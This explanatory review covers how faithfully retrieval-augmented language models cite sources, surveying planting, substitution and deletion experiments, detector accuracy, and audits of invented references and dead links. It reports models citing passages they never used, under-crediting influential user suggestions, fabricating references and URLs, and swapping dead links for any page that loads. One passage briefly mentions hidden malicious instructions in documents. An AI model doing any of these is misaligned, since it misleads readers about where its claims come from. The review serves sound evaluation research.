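TREC still uses human assessors alongside its automatic judge. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues describe a scheme that gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. To save effort, assessors check only the first citation in each sentence. The library answer would score 2/3 for both precision and recall, because the assessors would not check the page of opening hours.

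### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers often call support "faithfulness", but they use the same word for other properties that an entailment model cannot measure. In research on summaries, a summary is faithful if the text it summarises supports everything in it. In research on how models reach their outputs, an explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the output. If a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation gives low income as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful even if it sounds plausible.

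Wallat, Heuss and colleagues bring the word to citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They treat a citation that a model writes along with its answer as a kind of explanation, since it tells the reader where the answer came from. On their definition, a citation is faithful if three conditions hold:

- The cited document was among those the model had retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
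- The document causally influenced the statement.

In *post-rationalisation*, a model answers from memory and then cites a document that agrees. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" from memory and cite a retrieved page that confirms it. A model that took the answer from that page would produce the same output.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues make a related distinction in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023). A *corroborative* attribution identifies a source that agrees with the output, while a *contributive* attribution identifies a source that affected it. They formally define contributive attribution only for training documents, by comparing the model with a hypothetical one trained without the document. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the hypothetical model answers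 "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed, because the original answer doesn't follow from the new one. If it answers "3,475,000 metres", the document did not contribute, because only the wording has changed. Later researchers have applied the same distinction to passages in a model's context.

A source can contribute to a statement without corroborating it. If a model copies 47,000 from the wrong line of the library's report, the statement comes from the report, but the report contradicts it. If the model instead gets 41,000 from a news story and cites the report, the report corroborates the figure but did not contribute to it.

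### The same answer, written from memory

Suppose the model wrote all three statements about the library from memory, with no passages in its context. A separate program then found passages A, B, C and D and attached them in the same places as before.

The entailment model again accepts the first statement when given A and B together. It accepts the second given C and rejects the third given D, so recall is again (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3. When the model tests A and B separately, A is again sufficient to support the first statement and B contributes nothing, so precision is again (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1/2.

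The scores cannot differ, because ALCE calculates both from the statements and the cited passages, which are identical in the two cases. It uses no information about how the statements were produced. A more accurate entailment model or a careful human rater would not help, because either would be comparing the same texts. Worledge and colleagues note more generally that a corroborative attribution is independent of the model, and would still apply if a different model produced the same output. Only a transcript or an experiment on the model could distinguish the two cases.

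Some real systems work like the second version of the library example. Bohnet and colleagues tested one in which a large model answered questions without any documents, and a search program then looked for a passage to support each answer. Human raters judged 55.6% of the answers attributable to the passage supplied, although the model had answered without it. Those ratings were correct as judgments of whether the passages supported the answers.

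The best system that retrieved passages before answering scored higher, at 65.5%. The gap was much wider in ALCE, where ChatGPT's citation recall on one set of questions was 73.6% with passages in its context, but 26.7% when it answered from memory and software added the citations. A low score is still only weak evidence that a system answers from memory. Gao and colleagues found that the answers from memory were often correct but didn't resemble any retrieved passage closely enough for the software to find a match. A better search program would raise the score without changing where the answers came from. When a model has passages in its context and can cite one that agrees with its memory, the score doesn't provide even this weak evidence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found that entailment models did no better than chance at identifying claims that came from memory.

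### When a supporting source is enough

A reader who wants to know whether the library had 41,000 visits needs the annual report or an equally reliable source. The reader can check the figure there directly, so it doesn't matter whether the model read the report before answering. Bohnet and colleagues argue that citations also let readers judge how trustworthy a source is and notice qualifications that a short answer leaves out. Measuring support makes sense for these purposes, and a system that adds good citations after writing its answer is more useful to such a reader than one that reads its sources carefully but cites the wrong page.

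This measure works if the reader opens the source, has reason to trust it and relies only on the claims it supports. It fails when the reader wants to know about a particular document, such as an uploaded draft of the annual report. If the model recalls the figure 41,000 and cites the published report, the citation gets a full score, but the reader learns nothing about the draft. Claims that a document never mentions something cause a different problem, because there may be no passage to cite. *GANDR* lists them as a case that its verdicts do not yet handle properly.

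Citations added after the model has answered are also weaker evidence on disputed questions. The search program in Bohnet and colleagues' system retrieved 50 passages and chose the highest-ranked one that contained the model's answer. Suppose that 47 of the passages give 41,000 visits, three give 52,000, and the model has guessed 52,000. The program will cite one of the three, and the answer will count as supported. A reader who sees only that citation cannot tell that most of the passages contradict it. A model that read all 50 passages before answering could also choose badly, but the 47 passages cannot affect the answer if the search comes afterwards.

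Some professionals need to know both which sources agree with a text and which influenced it. In Worledge and colleagues' example, a lawyer uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer can use sources that agree with the contract to check that it complies with local law, and sources that influenced it to find out whether the model borrowed clauses from contracts written for another country. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be so complex that checking support is difficult, which gives readers more reason to care whether the model actually used those documents.

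Even accurate information about support may not change what readers do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues tested this in *PaperTrail* (2026) with 26 researchers, who edited text that a language model had written about scientific papers. The PaperTrail interface broke the model's answers into separate claims and showed which ones the papers supported. The researchers trusted the model less with PaperTrail than with ordinary source citations, but they kept just as much of its text. Many found the extra detail useful but cluttered, and checking it took effort they had little time for.

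## Testing whether a cited source was actually used

A model can state that the library had 41,000 visits and cite the annual report whether it read the figure there or recalled it from training. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by changing the documents and asking again. If the figure came from the report, changing it there should also change it in the answer. And if a citation records where a statement came from, adding irrelevant words to another document shouldn't change the citation.

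Wallat and colleagues proposed both tests in December 2024, in the paper that introduced the distinction between correct and faithful citations. They carried out the second test, and other researchers have since tried the first.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. Their questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. A search program supplied five passages for each question, and the experiment then had four steps:

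1. The model answered the question and cited passages for particular phrases. Asked for the biggest penguin in the world, for instance, it might cite a passage for "Emperor Penguin".
2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, typically two to four words or word fragments long, to the end of a different passage.
3. They gave the model the altered passages and asked the question again.
4. They checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

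The words "Emperor Penguin" at the end of an unrelated passage are not evidence about which penguin is biggest, so Wallat and colleagues took a citation to that passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

The result depended on which passage contained the planted phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, in 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it.

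The abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations", but that figure covers only the last of those arrangements. It also seems to leave out answers that no longer contained the phrase. Command R+ repeated the phrase in 63–70% of its second answers, and the 12% is 116 out of 936, although the researchers had prepared 1,344 questions with a random passage. So when Command R+ repeated a phrase that someone had planted in a relevant, uncited passage, it cited that passage 57% of the time. This doesn't mean that it post-rationalises 57% of its ordinary citations, because ordinary passages don't contain planted phrases.

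A moved citation is also only indirect evidence of where the answer came from, because the model may have taken its answer from the right passage and then cited the wrong one. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the planted words don't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this would require looking inside the model.

### Adding a control

In September 2026, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the planting test with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about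 Ledger was still there.

Their main addition was a control. A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtracted that rate:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted).

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the second term must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and the software always picked the most probable next word, so the model repeats its original answer. For a random passage, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 17 in 7,625, or 0.2%.

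The control made a large difference for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The researchers chose these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited the altered passage in 79–90% of cases if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, a rate that would look very bad without the control. A stricter count, limited to the sentence that supplied the planted words, gives an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

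For relevant, uncited passages, the effect was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on a set that uses general web pages. The effect varied about fivefold between datasets even though the model and prompt were the same, so a rate from a single dataset is weak evidence about a model in general.

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether rewarding correct answers also improves citations. They compared a Qwen model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward depended mostly on whether the final answer matched a reference. On the four datasets, Search-R1's rate differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8, and none of these differences was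 statistically significant. R-Search was worse on all four, and the difference was significant on the web pages, where its rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.9% for the original model.

There was little reason to expect this training to help, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites. Still, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. The agents were also given five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches. And because the original model had no extra training of any kind, comparing the agents with it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of extra training in general.

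Khan and Bhuyan raise another objection to the planting test. The prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the answer, so the model might cite it because it is following that instruction. This is hard to believe of the Ledger example, in which the planted words stop before naming a role, but nobody checked by hand how many other cases it would explain.

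### Changing a fact and asking again

Abbas and colleagues altered the evidence for the answer instead of planting words elsewhere. Their method, counterfactual value substitution, looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. One of their questions for Qwen2.5-7B was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended:

1. The model's first answer gave 1037 as the start, and the passages contained the same date.
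2. Software replaced 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The researchers asked the question again with the altered passages.
4. They looked at which date came back. An answer of 1866 would have come from the context, and an answer of 1037 from memory. They discarded cases in which the answer gave neither date.

The model wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two passages. No passage still contained that date, so the claim counts as coming from memory. When the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on "June 29, 1967", an absurd answer that did come from the passages.

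Abbas and colleagues put 800 questions to each of six small open models:

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of memory claims with a citation | Share of context claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
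| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, the share of claims made from memory rose with model size, although the 3B and 7B models were level and most of the evidence for the trend comes from the smallest and largest models. A plausible reason is that larger models store more knowledge that they can use. Size isn't the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate and is little more than half the size of the largest Qwen model. All six models are far smaller than leading commercial models, so extending the trend to those would be a guess.

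The four models with more than 1.5B parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same rate as for claims from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't use the presence of a citation to tell where a claim came from.

Entailment models could not identify which claims came from memory, and Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they memorized. That would explain the result in ordinary use, where memory and passage usually agree, but not in this experiment, which removed the original number from every passage. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claim's number, yet the entailment model rated them as better supported, on average, than claims from the context. A careful human reader would have noticed that the number in the passage was 1866. This result mostly shows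 that entailment models fail to detect changed numbers. The library example is a better argument that a passage's support for a claim doesn't establish where the claim came from.

Abbas and colleagues found and reported a serious flaw in the first version of the experiment. The software had changed the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 could have taken the year from the title. People who checked a sample of 97 labels disagreed with the software on 18, in 15 cases because of this flaw. Correcting it lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

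### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What the researchers changed | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallat and colleagues | Added a phrase to a relevant, uncited passage | Citations to that passage, apparently only where the phrase recurred | 57% |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Added four words to an uncited passage | Citations to that passage, among all claims tested | 2.9–14.8% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Replaced a number in every passage | Answers that kept the original number | 1.2–15.7% |

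The substitution test checks whether the answer changes. It ignores citations when it labels a claim, so a model that reads the right passage but cites the wrong one passes. The same model fails the planting test, which checks whether the citation moves. The two ranges at the bottom of the table therefore measure different failures, even though they look similar.

The gap between the two planting studies is harder to explain, because both used Natural Questions. Counting only answers that repeat the phrase would raise Khan and Bhuyan's rate, but not enough to close the gap. Even if just 60% of the answers had repeated it and every moved citation were among them, the rate would rise from 14.0% to only about 23% (14.0 / 0.6). The models and citation formats also differ. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the planted passage only by dropping the genuine one.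 Command R+ could cite several passages for the same phrase and may often have cited the planted passage alongside the genuine one.

The substitution rates also depend on the experimenters' choices. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 4.6% of cases when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, 8.2% when they used their default change of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. The rate also rose from 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt to 12.6% with four, but the number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

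The software produced some impossible dates, and a model that rejects them is behaving sensibly. The software treated numbers as years only if they fell between 1600 and 2029 and rescaled all others, which is presumably why it gave 1866 as the start of a medieval empire. The figures for small changes are probably the best available estimate of how often these models ignore a believable passage, but they cover only claims that contain a suitable number.

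### Removing parts of the context

Planting and substitution work only if the experimenter knows which words to alter. A more general test is to delete part of the context and measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the same answer.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with many random deletions. Suppose the context has d sentences, and let vᵢ be 1 if sentence i stays in and 0 if it is deleted. For each random set of deletions v, the method computes f(v), the probability that the model would produce its original answer. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

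log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of sentence i on the answer. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 sets of deletions were enough to estimate the weights for a context of 98 sentences, two of which mattered.

Random deletions help when sources repeat each other. Suppose the annual report and a press release both give 41,000 visits. The model gives that figure with probability 0.9 if it has at least one of the documents, and 0.1 if it has neither. Deleting only one doesn't change the probability, so a method that removes one document at a time would find no effect from either. ContextCite also tries deleting both. This lowers the left-hand side of the formula from log 9 to −log 9, a drop of about 4.4, and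 the best fit gives each document a weight of about 2.2.

ContextCite is good at finding text that changed an answer. When attackers hid malicious instructions in a document and the model followed them, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. It is less clear how well such methods identify the source of an ordinary claim. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that deletes one sentence at a time and compares the model's word probabilities before and after. The paper reports accuracy about 10.7% higher than earlier methods, but it measures accuracy by whether a method picks the sentence that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. If the model ignored that sentence and answered from memory, a method that correctly reported this would be scored as wrong.

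*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes one answer in which a cited passage had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited passages noticeably changed the output. This example can't show how common the pattern is, because it is a single case and the paper's threshold is designed to class about half of the passages as influential.

Deletion can also test leading commercial models, because the experimenter only has to compare answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven of them questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four attempts without it. Claude Opus 5.5 credited the suggestion in 10% of such cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17%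 and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but GPT-5.5 also credited 23% of suggestions that had made no difference. The results show that current models often leave out a source that changed their answer, which is the opposite error to post-rationalisation. The figures aren't rates of unfaithful citation, because the sources were users' suggestions and not documents.

### How a model decides to cite

Researchers can also look inside a model for the parts that produce citations. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B. Each of its layers contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which processes the information at each position.

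The experiment ran every question twice. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model received a document that read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" in one run and an irrelevant sentence with a similar structure in the other. The model's instructions were to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. After writing "Kampala", the model could begin a citation with an opening square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let D be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. A high D means the model is about to cite.

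In *activation patching*, the researchers copy the output of one component from one run into the other and see how far D moves. They calculate:

(D after copying − D with the irrelevant document) / (D with the relevant document − D with the irrelevant document).

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying a single head's output from the first run into the second raises D to 1, the copy restores (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, or half, of the difference.

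The process appears to begin by matching names. An MLP in the first layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes the result on to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activations at that one word in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question's wording is identical in both runs. Many components in layers 10 to 20 then each contribute a little. One of them, head 8 of layer 15, seems to be necessary, since corrupting it removed over 60% of the preference for citing, but no single head was sufficient. Components in later layers, including head 13 of layer 24, raise the bracket's score relative to the full stop.

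Van Dort and Heuss tested whether these components control citing by strengthening or weakening their outputs. Multiplying some outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying others by 0.6 removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

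Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing can run in parallel with answering. If the citation depended on the model having taken the answer from the document, they expected its internal state at the answer word to be crucial, but that state wasn't among the most important. Their interventions also changed citations much more than answers, which supports the same interpretation. But the researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may share components. A model that already knows the capital of Uganda could also answer from memory in both runs. The results are good evidence that a shortcut based on matching names influences citations in one small model, but weaker evidence that citing is separate from answering.

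Li and colleagues studied the other process by measuring how the outputs of individual heads and MLPs changed when they removed the most relevant sentence, which shows where the context affects the answer. They used Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models, so their list of components can't be matched directly to the one for Llama. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) reports that two kinds of model trained to cite learned to put citation markers in suitable places, but their claims didn't depend on the cited source. This would at least fit with there being separate processes.

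### Why a decent detector gives poor warnings

Rerunning every question with altered documents would take a lot of compute, so a developer might prefer a detector that scores each claim by how likely it is to come from memory. Researchers often summarise such a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen claim from memory scores higher than a randomly chosen claim from the context, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

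Suppose two claims from memory score 0.9 and 0.4, and three claims from the context score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each claim from memory with each claim from the context gives six pairs. The claim from memory has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Abbas and colleagues compared several detectors on the same claims:

| What the detector measures | Mean AUROC over six models |
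|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| How much they change the probabilities over the whole sentence | 0.67–0.70 |
| How much individual passages affect the claim's probability | 0.59–0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is close to chance. The best detectors compare what the model predicts with and without the passages. If the model would have given an answer such as "1037" without them, adding them changes its prediction little, which suggests that the answer came from memory.

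Even with an AUROC of 0.79, a detector's warnings are unreliable because most claims come from the context. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory and 920 from the context. Suppose also that the detector's scores form a bell curve of the same width for each group, with the curves far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.79. The developer has to choose a score above which the detector issues a warning.

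| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings, out of 80 claims from memory | 35 (44%) | 9 (12%) |
| False warnings, out of 920 claims from the context | 92 (10%) | 9 (1%) |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 28% | 50% |
| Claims from memory missed | 45 | 71 |

At the lower threshold, nearly three quarters of the detector's warnings are false. At the higher threshold, half are correct, but the detector misses almost nine in ten of the claims it should find.

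Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let a false warning cost 1 and a missed claim from memory cost c, and let p be the share of warnings that are correct. Each correct warning saves c and each false one costs 1, so warnings help on balance only if pc > 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + c).

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, more than half of the warnings must be correct for them to be worthwhile. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, the share of correct warnings never exceeded 45%, so by this standard warning readers did more harm than good for every model. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning, the share only has to exceed 25%, which the lower threshold in the example just achieves. It reduces the harm by 35 × 3 − 92 = 13 units, about 5% of the 80 × 3 = 240 units that would result from issuing no warnings.

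A real system would do worse, because it wouldn't be given the number to examine. When the detector had to check every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

A deeper problem is that the detector measures whether a model can produce a fact without the passage, and a model that can do this may still take the fact from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. The detector's AUROC was only 0.651 on these 220 claims.

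### When a claim depends on both memory and source

All of these tests classify a claim as coming from either memory or a source, but a claim can depend on both. For example, a model may vaguely recall that the library had about 41,000 visits and become confident of the figure when it reads the report.

Abbas and colleagues accept that a model might use a passage and still resist a false number in it. Some answers drew on both memory and context. Qwen2.5-14B was asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired and given passages altered to say 2029. It repeated that date but added that the dates seemed unusually high. About a quarter of its records contained the altered value, the original value and a similar objection. The researchers counted these answers as coming from the context. Excluding them would raise the model's rate of claims from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%.

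Removal tests have a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues point out that information can reinforce an answer without changing it, so "non-influential" in their study means only that they measured no change in the answer. Their scoring also drops cases where the model gives the suggested answer in exactly two of the four attempts made without the suggestion. These cases are the most likely to depend on both the suggestion and whatever else led the model to that answer.

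This objection means that the measured rates don't cleanly separate remembering from reading. The tests are still useful, because removal and substitution measure different things. Removal shows whether the model would have written the same thing without the source, while substitution shows whether it would have written something else if the source had been different. For the 191 claims that Qwen2.5-7B knew but changed to match the altered passages, removal would correctly suggest that the passages made no difference, and substitution would correctly suggest that they determined the answer.

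The right test depends on why someone wants the citation. A user who uploads a draft of the annual report needs the model's answer to change if the figure in the draft changes, so substitution is the better test. A user who suggests an answer and wants a second opinion needs to know whether the model would have given that answer without the suggestion, which calls for removal. When a source has partial influence, a graded score such as ContextCite's is more informative than a label of "used" or "not used", but someone must still decide how much influence a source needs before a citation to it counts as faithful.

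## Invented references, wrong attributions and altered quotations

Many citation errors are easier to detect than an unused source, because nobody has to experiment on the model. A reader can look up the source and find that it doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim. But no single check catches every error. The table shows five errors a model might make in an answer about the public library from the earlier examples.

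| What is false | Example | What readers are led to believe | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's existence | A citation to a study of library visits that nobody wrote | Somebody published the study | Looking it up |
| What the source contains | The annual report, cited for staff numbers that it doesn't give | The report gives the numbers | Reading it |
| The source's details | The right report, with a link to a different document | The link leads to the report | Looking it up and comparing every detail |
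| The quoted words | A sentence in quotation marks that isn't in the report | The report contains those exact words | Searching the report for the words |
| How the model got the words | An accurate quotation from a report that the model never opened | The model copied the words from the report | The transcript |

In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, Topaz and colleagues observe that every reference implies that its source exists and supports the claim. Readers usually also assume that the writer consulted the source. All three assumptions are false for an invented reference, but only the third is false for the accurate quotation in the last row. The audits below all compare text with sources, so they can't show how often a model quotes a source accurately without consulting it.

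### References to works that do not exist

The newest audit of invented references mainly shows how wrong such audits can be. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any source. In November, İlter replaced that figure with 0.14% (13 of 9,012 references) in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026).

The first audit read the citations from PDF files. Its software often captured extra text after a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, so valid identifiers appeared not to work. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter later traced 731 of the 939 supposedly missing works to entries in the authors' source files, and none of them was invented. Most of the invented references appeared in papers that the first audit had failed to read.

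İlter calls nine of the 13 invented references *chimeric* because they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites a real paper, Self-Refine, under its correct identifier, but with an invented list of authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. Someone who looks up the identifier will find a real paper on the right subject and may well accept the reference. İlter's software compared authors' names but flagged only two of the nine. To find the others, İlter had to read the entries, with help from Claude. A lookup therefore has to compare the title, authors and place of publication, not just confirm that the link works.

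Topaz and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a *Lancet* letter. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. The rate was one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* reports 4,046 fabricated references out of 97.1 million. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

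Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real works are always missing from the databases, so the researchers didn't try to decide which individual references were invented. Instead, they estimated how much the share of unmatched references had grown:

share invented ≈ share unmatched now − share unmatched before people widely used language models.

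By August 2025, this excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.27% in PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles), 0.39% in arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) and 1.91% in SSRN (social science and law). Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

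The two audits disagree widely about biomedical papers. HealthDay gives the *Lancet* rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000 papers. This must be a count of invented references, because it is higher than the share of papers affected. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled from PubMed Central had about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% is about 1,390 invented references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the *Lancet* rate.

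The *Lancet* figure is probably too low. Practical Neurology reports that the audit left out references without PubMed identifiers, which invented references are presumably less likely to have. Topaz and colleagues estimated how many of the references they flagged were truly fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed. The estimate from Zhao and colleagues could be too high if authors now cite more real works that the databases don't cover, because the method would count those as invented. But they consider it a lower bound, since they accepted titles with small errors as matches. I would not pick a figure from this range, but each audit used the same method throughout and found a steep rise, which is much harder to dismiss than the exact figures.

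Neither audit proves that language models caused the rise. Practical Neurology lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more unmatched references, with a correlation of 0.44, which points to language models.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that invented references are spread thinly over many papers, whereas İlter found 11 of the 13 in two papers. These findings are compatible, because the worst paper İlter found had seven invented references out of 336, about 2%, and Zhao and colleagues would also have classed it as lightly affected.

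Conference papers show the same rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that verified cases at SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

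Invented references are far less common in published papers than in the citations models produce when researchers ask for them. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references. Authors find many of their references without a model and presumably remove some of the invented ones before publication.

Models also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 addresses from ten OpenAI, Google and Anthropic systems, mostly from 2025. They counted an address as invented if it didn't load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. The rates ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%. Rao and colleagues call these lower bounds, but the archive is incomplete, so some addresses counted as invented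 may once have led to real pages.

Two of the ten systems were *deep research* agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. Together they had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the simpler search tools. Google's agent, with a rate of 13.3%, accounts for the entire difference. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search tools.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of links known to be dead fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to below 1% for each model. But a model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, whether or not the page supports the claim.

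### Real sources with wrong details

A reference can point to a real work but give the wrong year, authors or identifier. Claude, for example, dated Illingworth's 2018 paper to 2019. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a study in which Rao and Callison-Burch checked each field of the references to 931 papers and found that the DOI was consistently the least accurate. This makes sense because a model can often work out a plausible year or journal from the subject, but it has to reproduce a DOI's arbitrary string of digits exactly.

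İlter's software found 41 references to real works with an identifier that didn't work or belonged to something else, about three times the number of invented references. These errors are usually less serious, since a reader can still find the work by its title, but someone who follows a broken identifier may wrongly conclude that the work doesn't exist. People made such mistakes long before language models, so a wrong digit is weak evidence that a machine wrote the reference.

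### Real sources that lack the claim

A working link to a relevant page looks reassuring, but the page may not contain the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with citations. Software paired each sentence with the pages it cited and checked whether each page loaded. A language model then judged whether the page was about the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

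| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column is probably too harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, which the model may not have intended. It also judged each page separately, so a sentence that two sources support only in combination could fail twice. The sample may also be small. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but every model's reported rate of successful answers is a multiple of one in thirty, which suggests that each model answered only about 30.

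When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models were overloaded with information and confused their sources. Longer searches may also have led the models to make more detailed claims, which are harder for any one page to support. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

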